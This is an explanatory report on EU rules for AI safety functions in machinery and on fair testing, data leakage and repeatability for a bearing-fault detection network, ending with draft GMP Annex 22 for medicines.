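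A network that stops a fan to prevent injury clearly fits the definition, and a model that forecasts the fan's electricity use does not. R. Stahl's camera check of explosion-protected lamps is harder to classify. Its purpose is quality control, but a missed assembly error could put a dangerous lamp into an explosive atmosphere. The amendment's preamble emphasises the purpose the provider gives the system, but the exception in the articles depends on the consequences of failure. Only the articles are binding, so a provider cannot safely rely on calling the system "quality control".

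The amendment also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will contain the requirements. The European Commission must add them through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

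Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A machine that meets them is also presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The EU officially recognised the first such standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machine builders. The standard covers a provider's quality management, so it does not specify how many faults the fan plant's network may miss.

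Some monitoring systems could still come directly under the AI Act. IBF Solutions notes that AI in machinery can be high-risk because of the field it is used in. One such field is the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, where the requirements for AI safety components apply from 2 December 2027. The same fan network could therefore be subject to different rules in a power station and a furniture factory.

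A plant operator who adds a network to existing fans also has to check whether this is a "substantial modification", because whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The Machinery Regulation defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain further protective measures. Adding an advisory network would rarely meet this definition, but replacing a working vibration trip with a network that misses more faults might.

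### Does "self-evolving behaviour" include a frozen model?

The Machinery Regulation requires independent assessment for six categories of product. According to a European Parliament summary, two of these concern safety functions "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

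The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers the fan network, whose weights do not change in use. If it does, an independent organisation has to assess the network. If it does not, the network may not need this assessment, and could then also fall outside the high-risk category and the AI requirements due in 2028.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the law covers frozen models because it is concerned with systems whose behaviour comes from learning, and these remain unpredictable after training ends. One of the Machinery Regulation's criteria for compulsory assessment supports this argument because it refers to uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies, which also applies to frozen networks. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit commercially from this broad interpretation.

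The wording better supports the narrow interpretation. The two categories already specify machine learning, so "self-evolving" would add nothing if it described every trained model. IBF Solutions also quotes a risk assessment passage about hazards that, when a machine goes on the market, are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A frozen model has no intended evolution. Planned retraining complicates this, because the fans' behaviour would change during their working life even though each version of the model stays fixed.

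The Commission has not yet published guidance on this point. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the guide's editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even a finished chapter would not be binding. Officials explain in the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that the guide will offer examples and best practices, while binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

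Manufacturers whose machines go on sale in early 2027 may therefore have no clear answer when they decide whether to have them assessed. The cautious choice is to ask an assessment organisation early, because an unnecessary assessment would take time and money, but skipping a compulsory one would make the sale illegal.

### The dispute over the 2026 amendment

The legislators made the amendment because they considered the old definition of a safety component too unclear and saw a risk that harmless systems would count as high-risk. They also wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and to simplify the rules for machine builders while keeping a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the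 complete machine under another.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change in an article for Social Europe, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. It attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Its main concern is that legislators removed known requirements before anyone had written their replacements. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but these standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

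The amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, to August 2028 as well. Those requirements are already law and will start to apply on that date. Machinery will have no equivalent requirements until the Commission adopts them, so a delay at the Commission could extend the wait for machinery alone.

The ETUC also states that the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is largely true, although manufacturers must already assess the hazards of self-evolving behaviour. EUROGIP adds that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. In 2027, a fan manufacturer would have to address the danger of flying fragments whether or not the fan contained AI, but would have much less specific direction on training data or on monitoring the network after sale.

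The ETUC is also concerned that narrower definitions could exclude systems that protect workers, such as AI that should make a forklift brake for pedestrians. The new definition appears to cover this system because its purpose is to prevent injury. However, the system could still fall outside the high-risk category if the forklift needs no independent assessment. For a frozen model, whether it needs one may again depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which could matter more to workers than the new definition does.

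### The United States and India

The United States has no equivalent federal rules for AI in machinery. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also requires guards on dangerous machines, including fans with blades less than seven feet above the floor. Plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must carry out a formal hazard analysis and maintain their safety equipment, and OSHA accepts the American version of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice. These duties apply to the fan stop whether it uses a neural network or a fixed limit.

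India adopted TR 5469 as a national standard in June 2024, which gives Indian plants and assessors the same technology classes and usage levels. The text is still guidance, and adopting it did not create a legal duty to classify or test a network in any particular way.

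## Collecting data and separating training from test

Whichever rules apply to the fan network, the evidence for it must come from recordings of healthy and failing bearings. The plant must decide which recordings it needs, find substitutes for those it cannot get, and withhold some from the developers so that the test is fair.

### Writing down the operating domain

In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) offer a template for documenting models that process industrial sensor data. They recommend describing the operating domain by its machines, site, operating modes and surroundings, for example by giving an acceptable range for each sensor. The fans' domain might cover 40 fans of one model, running at three fixed speeds in air between −10 and 40 °C, with one type of sensor at one mounting point. If the domain excludes start-up, when vibration changes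 quickly, something other than the network has to protect people during that time.

The next step is to list the faults that can occur within the domain. For the fans, these are damage to the inner ring, outer ring, balls or cage. The list should also include harmless conditions that resemble a fault, such as dust on the fan wheel or vibration from a neighbouring fan, because a network trained without them may stop the fan when they occur.

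The plant can then count its recordings for each combination. Four fault types, three speeds and two seasons make 24 combinations. The fleet has eight faults a year, so at least 16 combinations have no data after the first year. If all 24 were equally likely, about nine would still be empty after three years. If cage faults make up a tenth of all faults, the plant can expect two or three of them in that time, too few to cover their six combinations of speed and season.

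Windmann and colleagues also suggest plotting the distribution of each important measurement in the training data and calculating how far each test scenario departs from it. Checking measurements one at a time can miss gaps, because the data may include many hot days and many fast fans but no fast fan on a hot day. The list of faults also includes only faults that engineers already know about, and Fink and colleagues count detecting unknown types of degradation among the problems deep learning has yet to solve.

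### Filling the gaps

The quickest way to get data on a rare fault is to create the fault deliberately. Engineers can cut a small pit in a bearing ring, install the bearing in a spare fan and record it at every speed. This shows whether the system, from the sensor to the switch, reacts to a known defect, but not how often it would detect natural wear, which produces damage of other shapes. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, trained networks on artificially damaged bearings from Paderborn University and tested them on bearings that had worn out in lifetime tests. Their selected network had a macro-F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 combines, for each class, the share of cases found and the share of predictions that are correct, then averages the results over the classes.

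Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* that taking a test rig apart to change the bearing often alters its vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. If engineers reassemble the spare fan only when installing damaged bearings, the network could learn to detect reassembly rather than the fault. They can avoid this by installing several healthy bearings in the same way.

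A test rig can also produce damage by overloading a bearing until it fails. This damage grows by itself, so it is closer to real wear than a machined pit, but the overload speeds it up. The rig therefore cannot show how long a fan bearing takes to go from the first detectable damage to breaking up, and the claim that the fan can be stopped in time depends on how long this takes.

Simulation works best for faults whose effects engineers can describe exactly, such as a sensor stuck at one value. Simulated bearing damage, by contrast, includes only the physics that someone wrote into the simulation. Average scores also depend on which faults are simulated. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, added ten kinds of artificial fault to electricity readings from 12 building meters. Sudden spikes were fairly easy to detect, but every model did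 poorly on stuck readings, so a team could raise its average score by simulating more spikes.

Data from other sites can include real machine wear, but differences in equipment can make them hard to use. Knap and colleagues trained networks on recordings with 12,000 readings a second and tested them on recordings from the same rig with 48,000, where the networks scored only 0.36. They did not convert the recordings to a common rate, so a window of 2,048 readings covered a quarter as much time in the test as in training. Conversion might have raised the score, but it is possible only if a site records its sensor settings.

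If no source can supply data for a combination of conditions, the plant can narrow the operating domain to exclude it or rely on another protective layer for it. Keeping the combination in the domain without data would mean making an unchecked claim.

### Labels and faults found only on opening the machine

If a technician opens a bearing and finds a cracked cage, the last recordings came from a faulty bearing, but nobody can tell when the crack began. Recordings from a year earlier probably came from a healthy bearing, and those from the weeks before the repair could be either. The plant can mark the recordings from those weeks as uncertain and leave them out of training. In testing, it can measure how long before the repair the alarm came, which does not require knowing when the crack began.

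In *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing the date from which to label recordings as failure when bearings are run until they fail. One method uses the first reading above a fixed level, either 5 or 10 times the acceleration of gravity. This worked reasonably well on one dataset, but no single level worked consistently on another. They preferred a method that sorts recordings into four groups by similarity and labels the groups that occur mostly near the end of the run as failure. An earlier start date adds windows with only slight damage to the failure class, so the same network would appear to miss more failures.

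Labels for healthy fans are even less certain because nobody opens a fan that seems to be working. If technicians open fans only after an alarm, they will confirm detections and false alarms but find few missed faults, so the detection rate will look too high. To correct this, the plant could open a random sample of bearings at scheduled replacement, regardless of the network's scores. The technician should record the findings before looking at the score.

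A bearing can also have two faults at once. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate yes-or-no label for each fault type instead of one label per bearing. The researchers tried this on 33 bearings, 14 of which had two faults. With these labels, a model trained only on healthy bearings and single faults could still report combinations, which a model restricted to one answer per bearing cannot do.

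### How leakage works in the Case Western data

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data and inflates the test results. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) links such incorrect evaluations to people using convenient machine-learning tools without understanding the algorithms. Specialists in bearing diagnosis also make this mistake, and the standard example involves the field's most widely used dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU).

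The CWRU researchers used electrical discharges to make pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm across in bearings. They installed the bearings in a motor rig and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. They had only one pair of healthy bearings. Matania and colleagues count 416 recordings in the dataset but only 12 distinct faults.

Suppose a researcher cuts a ten-second recording, with 12,000 readings a second, into 58 windows of 2,048 readings. A random split that assigns 80% of all windows to training will put about 46 of these in the training set and 12 in the test set, and will divide every other recording in the same way. All 58 windows come from the same bearing and the same assembly of the rig and have the same label, so the network can classify the 12 test windows by their resemblance to the 46 training windows. It can score well by recognizing any peculiarity of the recording,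 such as how tightly the bearing sat in its housing, without learning what damage looks like.

Many researchers split the data by load instead, which keeps each recording whole. But Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) explain in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that the same faulty bearings appear at every load, so a network trained on a bearing at one horsepower can recognise that bearing at three. The healthy recordings are even harder to divide because they all come from a single pair of bearings. Rosa and colleagues put all the healthy recordings in the test set and trained the network to distinguish each type of fault from the others.

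An invented example by Vieira and colleagues shows that leakage can push a score above what is possible. Each of their 48 bearings has three features that depend on its condition, with an average of 0 if it is healthy and 1.5 if it is faulty. Each bearing also has a feature of its own, with an average of 8, that identifies it but has nothing to do with the fault. All features include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a new bearing, the best method is to average the three useful features and report a fault if the result exceeds 0.75. With equal numbers of healthy and faulty bearings, its accuracy is

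Φ(1.5√3 / 2) ≈ 0.903

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the test samples came from bearings used in training, measured accuracy exceeded this limit. Leakage also favoured the wrong model. The more flexible of two models looked better in the leaky test, but the simpler one was more accurate on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

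### Repeating the tests with separate bearings

Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, trained commonly cited diagnosis networks with the usual split by load, then with different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. Abburi and colleagues compared random splits with splits by bearing for simpler models, using CWRU and XJTU, a dataset of bearings that ran to failure. Matania and colleagues tested two simple methods, first with windows divided at random between training and test, then with all recordings of a given fault in the same set.

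| Study | Data and method | Accuracy with shared bearings | Accuracy with separate bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and colleagues | CWRU, deep networks | 95% | 53% |
| Abburi and colleagues | CWRU, naive Bayes | 85.8% | 69.5% |
| Abburi and colleagues | XJTU, support vector machine | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| Matania and colleagues | CWRU, nearest neighbour and random forest | Close to 90% | Worse than always choosing the most common class |

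The CWRU results of Hendriks and Abburi still include some leakage, because both teams used the same healthy bearings in training and test. The XJTU figure of 89% also looks better than it is, because most XJTU windows are healthy and random guessing in proportion to class size already scores about 83%. The same model's macro-F1, which gives rare faults equal weight, fell from 0.78 to 0.31.

*Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* compares six common methods on two datasets and reports accuracy drops of more than 40%, depending on the split. Of 55 earlier papers that used the Paderborn data, it identifies ten as likely to be affected by leakage and only six as handling it properly.

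In these comparisons, moving bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training, so a network might score worse because it learned from fewer examples. Vieira and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training each network once and changing only the test set. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random window with a given fault scores higher than a random window without it, averaged over fault types. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results for networks that used the raw vibration signal.

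| Test data | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 63% | 54% | 87% |
| Training bearings in another condition | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Another recording of a training bearing in the same condition | – | 99% | – |
| A later part of a training recording | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The CWRU case is extreme because each network trained on only three recordings, none of them from a healthy bearing. But a shortage of training data cannot explain why the networks scored 100% on their training bearings and did little better than guessing on new ones.

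On the Ottawa data, known bearings gave a much smaller advantage. One likely reason is that each bearing was recorded before and after it was damaged, so recognising the bearing does not reveal whether it is faulty. The fan data can have the same protection if the plant keeps recordings of every failed bearing from when it was healthy.

Some published results contradict this pattern. The team that created the Paderborn dataset reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and test, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result. They also checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition or a similar factor, and one did not explain its method. All 18 reported results above 94%. An assessor given such a figure by a supplier should first ask whether any bearing appears in both training and test.

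Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of training bearings while keeping the amount of training roughly constant. Networks trained on more bearings did better on new ones. For the fans, another million windows from the same bearings would probably help less than data from a few more failed bearings.

Results for new bearings also differed by fault type. On the Ottawa data, a network set to find 90% of windows with inner-ring faults also flagged about 7% of windows without them. When set to find 90% of windows with cage faults, it flagged 46% of windows without them.

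### Rules for a fair test

The split between training and test data has to match the claim made for the model. Vieira and colleagues recommend testing on unseen sensors, unseen groups of neighbouring sensors or whole unseen machines, depending on where the model will be used. The claim for the fans covers 40 particular machines, but their bearings wear out and are replaced, so the test needs bearings that were not in the training data. If the plant also wants to use the network on a 41st fan, it should test on fans that were left out of training entirely. Fans that share a frame should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, because each sensor may pick up vibration from the neighbouring fan.

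In product inspection, the unit to keep together is often a batch, because parts from one batch share the same material and tool wear. All pictures of a part also have to stay in the same set. In the Bosch system, a random split of single pictures could put 30 views of a needle in the training set and the other six in the test set.

Knap and colleagues split the data into training and test sets before cutting any windows, so no recording appears in both. The same bearing can still appear in both, however. Their networks scored a perfect 1.00 on CWRU data at a new load, where the faulty bearings were the same as in training, but only 0.33 on new Paderborn bearings.

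Splitting the data by time imitates real use, since a network always works on data recorded after its training. Windmann and colleagues recommend leaving a gap between the training and test periods because neighbouring readings resemble each other. The plant could train the network on two years of data, skip a month and test on the following year. If faults take about a week to develop, a month is long enough to keep one fault from starting in the training data and ending in the test data.

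Even when the data are split by time, the test may underestimate how often the network causes false stops on new bearings. The fans' bearings last about five years, so most of those running in the test year also supplied healthy training data, and the network may cause fewer false stops on these. The plant should therefore count false stops separately for bearings installed after the training period.

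Leakage can also occur during data preparation. Engineers often rescale readings using their average and spread, which they have to calculate from the training data alone. The same applies to choosing which measurements to use. If they create extra examples by altering recordings, they should do so after the split, or altered copies of test recordings may end up in the training data.

Repeated testing also leaks information, even if no test recording enters the training set. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its network on the same 100 fault episodes, and each version would detect 90% of faults in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% by luck. The team should choose between versions using other data and save the test set for the final one.

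The simplest safeguard is to give the test recordings and their labels to someone outside the development team. That person runs the frozen model, reports the result and logs every run. If the developers find out which faults the network missed and change it in response, those faults become development data. The next test then needs new faults, which take a long time to collect when only eight occur a year.

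### Do pretrained models reduce the need for site data?

A time-series foundation model is a large network already trained on measurements from many sources. Fink and colleagues explain that retraining an existing network for a similar task typically takes much less data than training a new one. Some foundation models need no retraining, which is attractive for a plant with few recorded faults.

In an August 2026 study, Wen and Chen compared three of these models with small detectors fitted to data from each task. In one test, which used simulated jet engines run until they failed, the detectors had to score windows from an engine's last 30 operating cycles higher than earlier ones. The researchers divided 100 engines into five groups, tested on each group in turn and fitted the small detectors to 512 healthy windows from the other four.

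The foundation model MOMENT reached an AUROC of 0.731, while a small network trained to reconstruct healthy signals reached 0.957. Isolation Forest, an older method without a neural network, reached 0.952. The difference between MOMENT and the small network was much larger once the researchers set an alarm threshold at the level exceeded by 5% of the training scores. The small network then flagged 82% of the windows close to failure, and MOMENT flagged 8%. Both models score a signal by how badly they reconstruct it, but MOMENT had not been fitted to healthy engines, so it may have reconstructed signals from worn engines almost as well as signals from healthy ones.

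MOMENT also did worse on recordings of pump sounds, with an AUROC of 0.550 against 0.694 for the best fitted method. TimesFM, a foundation model that forecasts readings, predicted buildings' electricity use more accurately than the fitted methods. Its advantage in detecting faults was small and depended on the measure, and the faults in that test were artificial.

Wen and Chen used the foundation models as supplied and tested only a small version of MOMENT. Larger models, or models retrained on a plant's own data, might do better. Computing time would matter little for the fans, since MOMENT took about 13 milliseconds per window on a graphics processor and each fan produces one window a minute.

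The 40 fans produce 512 windows of data in about 13 minutes, but the plant would need to collect them over a much longer period to cover every speed and season. Recordings of faults are much scarcer, and a foundation model does not supply recordings of cage damage on these fans. Even if the model needed no site data for training, the plant would still need recordings of its own faults to test it. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because the model's developers may have included the same recordings in its training data.

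## Checking that the model gives the same answer twice

A test result is useful only if the fan network behaves in the plant as it did in the test. Detecting 95 of 100 recorded fault episodes would mean little if the network could give different alarms for the same faults tomorrow, on another computer or after a technician refits a sensor. In 2019, Santhanam and colleagues listed repeatability among the serious concerns that remained about AI applications. An engineer can divide repeatability into four questions, each with its own test.

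| Question | Test at the fan plant |
|---|---|
| Does the frozen model return the same output for the same input? | Process stored windows many times on one controller and compare the scores |
| Does it still do so on other hardware, with other software or with compressed weights? | Process the same windows on the old and new versions and count the changed verdicts |
| Does the whole chain give the same verdict when someone measures again? | Record the same fan twice, then refit the sensor and record it again |
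| Does a retrained model behave the same? | Train several networks that differ only in their random seed and compare their verdicts |

A repeatability test keeps the setup the same, for example by processing the same stored windows twice on one controller or recording a fan twice without touching the sensor. Changing the hardware, refitting the sensor or retraining the network between runs makes it a test of reproducibility.

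### The same input on the same computer

A frozen network is a fixed formula, so it should always give the same result. However, computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, which makes the order of the operations matter. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so a computer using it calculates

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

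In the first line, the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets.

Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor divides the sum among many processors working in parallel, then combines their partial sums. If the program adds the partial sums as they become ready, their order can change from one run to the next. Some software also divides the sum differently depending on how many inputs it processes together.

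Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of this grouping in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large language model, a network that generates text, the same prompt 1,000 times, set it to always choose the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), and then eight diverged from the rest. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical.

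The fan network is less vulnerable to tiny differences than a language model because it calculates a separate score for each window. A language model uses each word it generates as input for the next, so one tiny difference can change everything that follows. Even so, the fan network's scores may differ in their last digits if one plant computer processes windows from all 40 fans in groups whose size varies with the traffic.

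To check this, the team could take 10,000 stored windows, including all the recorded faults and the windows with scores closest to the threshold. It would process each window 100 times, alone and in groups, on an idle computer and a busy one, and after a restart. It should compare complete scores, not just verdicts, because a small variation that leaves one window's verdict unchanged could change the verdict for a window closer to the threshold. A large variation is usually due to a mistake, such as leaving on dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. Many software libraries have a setting that fixes the order of calculation, which is usually slower, but the fan network can run more slowly and still finish in time.

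### Other hardware, new software and compressed weights

Two computers can each be repeatable and still disagree with each other in the last digits, because their processors split up long sums differently. A software update can also change the last digits. Requiring identical digits on different hardware is therefore often unrealistic. The team can instead set a tolerance in advance and count how many verdicts change.

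Suppose a fan stops when its score exceeds 0.5, and one window in 1,000 has a score between 0.49 and 0.51, spread evenly over that range. If a new processor shifts scores by up to 0.000001, only windows within that distance of 0.5 can fall on the other side of the threshold. That is one window in ten million, or about two a year across the fleet.

Compression causes much larger shifts. To fit a network on a small controller, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. With 255 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.008, so weights of 0.0137 and 0.0142 both become 0.0157. If the combined rounding shifts the scores by up to 0.005, the verdict could change for one window in 2,000, or about 10,500 windows a year.

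Because most windows come from healthy fans, the compressed network could agree with the original on 99.95% of windows and still miss the early stages of cage faults. The team should count changed verdicts separately for each type of fault and check whether any fan would stop later than before. It is safer to treat the compressed network as a new model and repeat the full test.

### Measuring the same part again

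Rerunning the model on stored windows cannot detect variation that arises before the recording reaches the network, for example from a loose sensor or a change in lighting, so someone has to measure the same object again.

Suppose an operator puts the same 200 parts through a camera inspection system twice. The system passes 180 parts both times, rejects 12 both times and gives different results for the other 8. The two inspections agree on 192 parts, or 96%.

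This figure looks better than it is because most of the parts pass. If four parts changed in each direction, each inspection passed 184 parts (92%) and rejected 16 (8%). Two inspections that passed and rejected parts at random in those proportions would agree on

0.92² + 0.08² = 0.8528

or about 85% of parts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

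kappa = (0.96 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.73

The rejected parts matter most for safety. The system rejected 20 parts at least once and changed its verdict on 8 of them (40%). Of the 16 parts it rejected the first time, 4 passed the second time. An operator who routinely retested rejected parts would therefore get a quarter of them accepted.

The study also suggests a rough minimum for the number of borderline parts. If the system rejects a part with probability p at each inspection, the two verdicts on that part differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Eight changes therefore suggest at least about 16 borderline parts. Some of these probably passed twice by luck and are among the 180.

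The direction of the changes can help to explain them. If all eight parts had failed first and passed later, kappa would still be about 0.73, but this would happen by chance in only one of 256 studies. It would be more likely that something changed between the inspections. For example, the first round of handling might have knocked dust off the parts. The team can also run the network again on the stored pictures of the eight parts. If it repeats its original verdicts, the variation comes from the pictures, and the team should check the lighting, the camera and how the parts are positioned.

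Two inspections give only a rough idea of how the system treats any one part. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, Klimas describes the Knapp method, which makers of injectable drugs use to compare automated inspection with human inspectors. Inspectors examine a set of test containers repeatedly to establish how likely they are to reject each one. The machine must then do at least as well on the same set. The method concentrates effort on difficult containers, whereas 180 of the 200 parts in the example revealed little.

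A technician could record a healthy fan ten times, then record it ten more times at the same speed, removing and refitting the sensor before each recording. Any extra variation in the second set comes from the mounting. A second technician should repeat the test, because one person may always tighten the sensor in the same way. The team also needs these measurements with a faulty bearing. A deliberately damaged bearing in a spare fan suits this better than a naturally failing one, which could get worse between recordings.

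Small mounting effects can greatly change how often the system stops fans. If refitting all the sensors raised the scores by one standard deviation, a threshold set four standard deviations above the average healthy score would cause about 78 false stops a day across the fleet instead of two, without any change to the network. If refitting lowered the scores instead, false stops would become rarer, but faults would have to grow larger before they triggered a stop. A drop in scores is more dangerous than a rise, and the plant would be less likely to notice it.

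### Training again with another seed

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds have different weights, and they can disagree even if their test scores are equal. If each detects 90 of 100 fault episodes, both might miss the same ten, or each might miss a different ten, in which case they disagree on 20.

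Disagreement is especially likely in conditions that the training data do not cover. Suppose a very simple network calculates its score from two measurements of bearing damage:

s = w₁a + w₂b

Here a is the strength of a ringing sound typical of damaged bearings, and b is the overall vibration level. The network should output 1 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. In all the available data, a and b are both 1 for faulty bearings and both 0 for healthy ones. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give perfect results in both training and testing.

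The seed determines which pair of weights the training finds. Because a and b are always equal in the training data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays fixed. Weights that start at 0.6 and 0.2 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at 0.1 and 0.7 end at 0.2 and 0.8. If the plant later runs the fans at a lower speed, where a damaged bearing still rings (a = 1) but the overall vibration stays low (b = 0), the first network gives a score of 0.7 and the second a score of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first network stops the fan. Both networks give the same scores on the original data, so no test on that data could have shown which one to choose.

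This problem is called underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google measured it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and about two percentage points on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures. These were everyday photographs, so the size of the effect may be quite different for bearings, but the same kind of test would work on the fans.

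The team could train ten networks with different seeds, then compare them on the ordinary test data and on recordings from a speed left out of training. If the ten agree on the ordinary data but not at the new speed, the training data do not determine how a network should handle that speed. The team then has to add recordings from that speed to the training data or exclude it from the operating domain. Picking the network that scores best at the new speed is a poor solution, because that network would need another fair test.

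Windmann and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds for splitting the data, setting the initial weights and training. They also recommend storing the versions of the code, software libraries and dataset with every result. These records help another team repeat the training and trace the cause of any difference. But training with a fixed seed gives only one of the many networks that the same data could produce, so a supplier that reports a single training run has not shown how much the result depends on the seed.

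Seed variation does not make a frozen model less repeatable. If the plant tests one set of weights and uses exactly that set, the test results apply to it regardless of what other seeds would have produced, but those results do not apply to a retrained version.

### Why a repeatable model can be repeatably wrong

Repeatability tests check whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct. A program that always reports "healthy" would pass all four tests and miss every fault. In the repeat-inspection example, both results may be wrong for any of the 180 parts that passed twice or the 12 that failed twice.

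Consistent errors can be harder to protect against than random ones. Suppose two inspection systems each miss 2% of defective parts. The first is equally likely to miss any defective part, independently on each inspection. The second always misses one type of defect and always finds the rest. Inspecting every part twice, and rejecting it if either inspection finds a defect, reduces the first system's misses to 0.02² = 0.04%. The second system still misses 2%, although it is more repeatable.

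Consistent errors can also look reasonable to the people who review them. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. One of his clients, a medicine manufacturer, used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, and its quality team approved each rating. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk, including some that were high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at the other site because it did packaging. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

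### Draft Annex 22 of the EU medicines guide

The EU's rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), may soon make repeatability a condition for using AI. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspection authorities, consulted on a draft annex about AI from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learn from data and have uses it calls critical, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

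The draft allows only static models with deterministic output in critical uses. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and deterministic output means that identical inputs give identical outputs. The draft concludes that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, but can use them for other tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

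The requirement for identical outputs corresponds to the first of the four questions, but the draft does not specify whether every digit of a score has to match or only the verdict. If every digit has to match, a network on a graphics processor could fail because of rounding differences that never change a decision. The draft covers new hardware and retraining through change control, which requires the manufacturer to evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and to justify a decision not to retest. The draft does not explicitly require manufacturers to measure the same object twice or to compare random seeds.

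Most of the draft concerns whether the model is right, not whether it is repeatable:

- Before testing, an expert in the process approves a description of the intended use, including rare variations in the input, and sets the acceptance criteria. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well that process performs.
- The test data cover all relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, with enough examples of each for adequate statistical confidence. Their labels need a very high degree of correctness, for example through checks by several experts.
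- Developers have no access to the test data, and the manufacturer records when and how often it uses them. Physical objects used in training cannot normally appear in the final test.
- During testing, the system records which features of the input contributed to each decision, and someone reviews whether they are relevant. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided".
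- In operation, the manufacturer guards against unauthorised changes to the model and monitors both its performance and any drift in its input data.

The manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But the manufacturer then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task, and may need to have every output reviewed. Bhandari considers this the harder option because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

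### Objections to the draft

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency is revising the draft (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that one of the main themes was opposition to banning specific technologies outright. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use and the controls around it.

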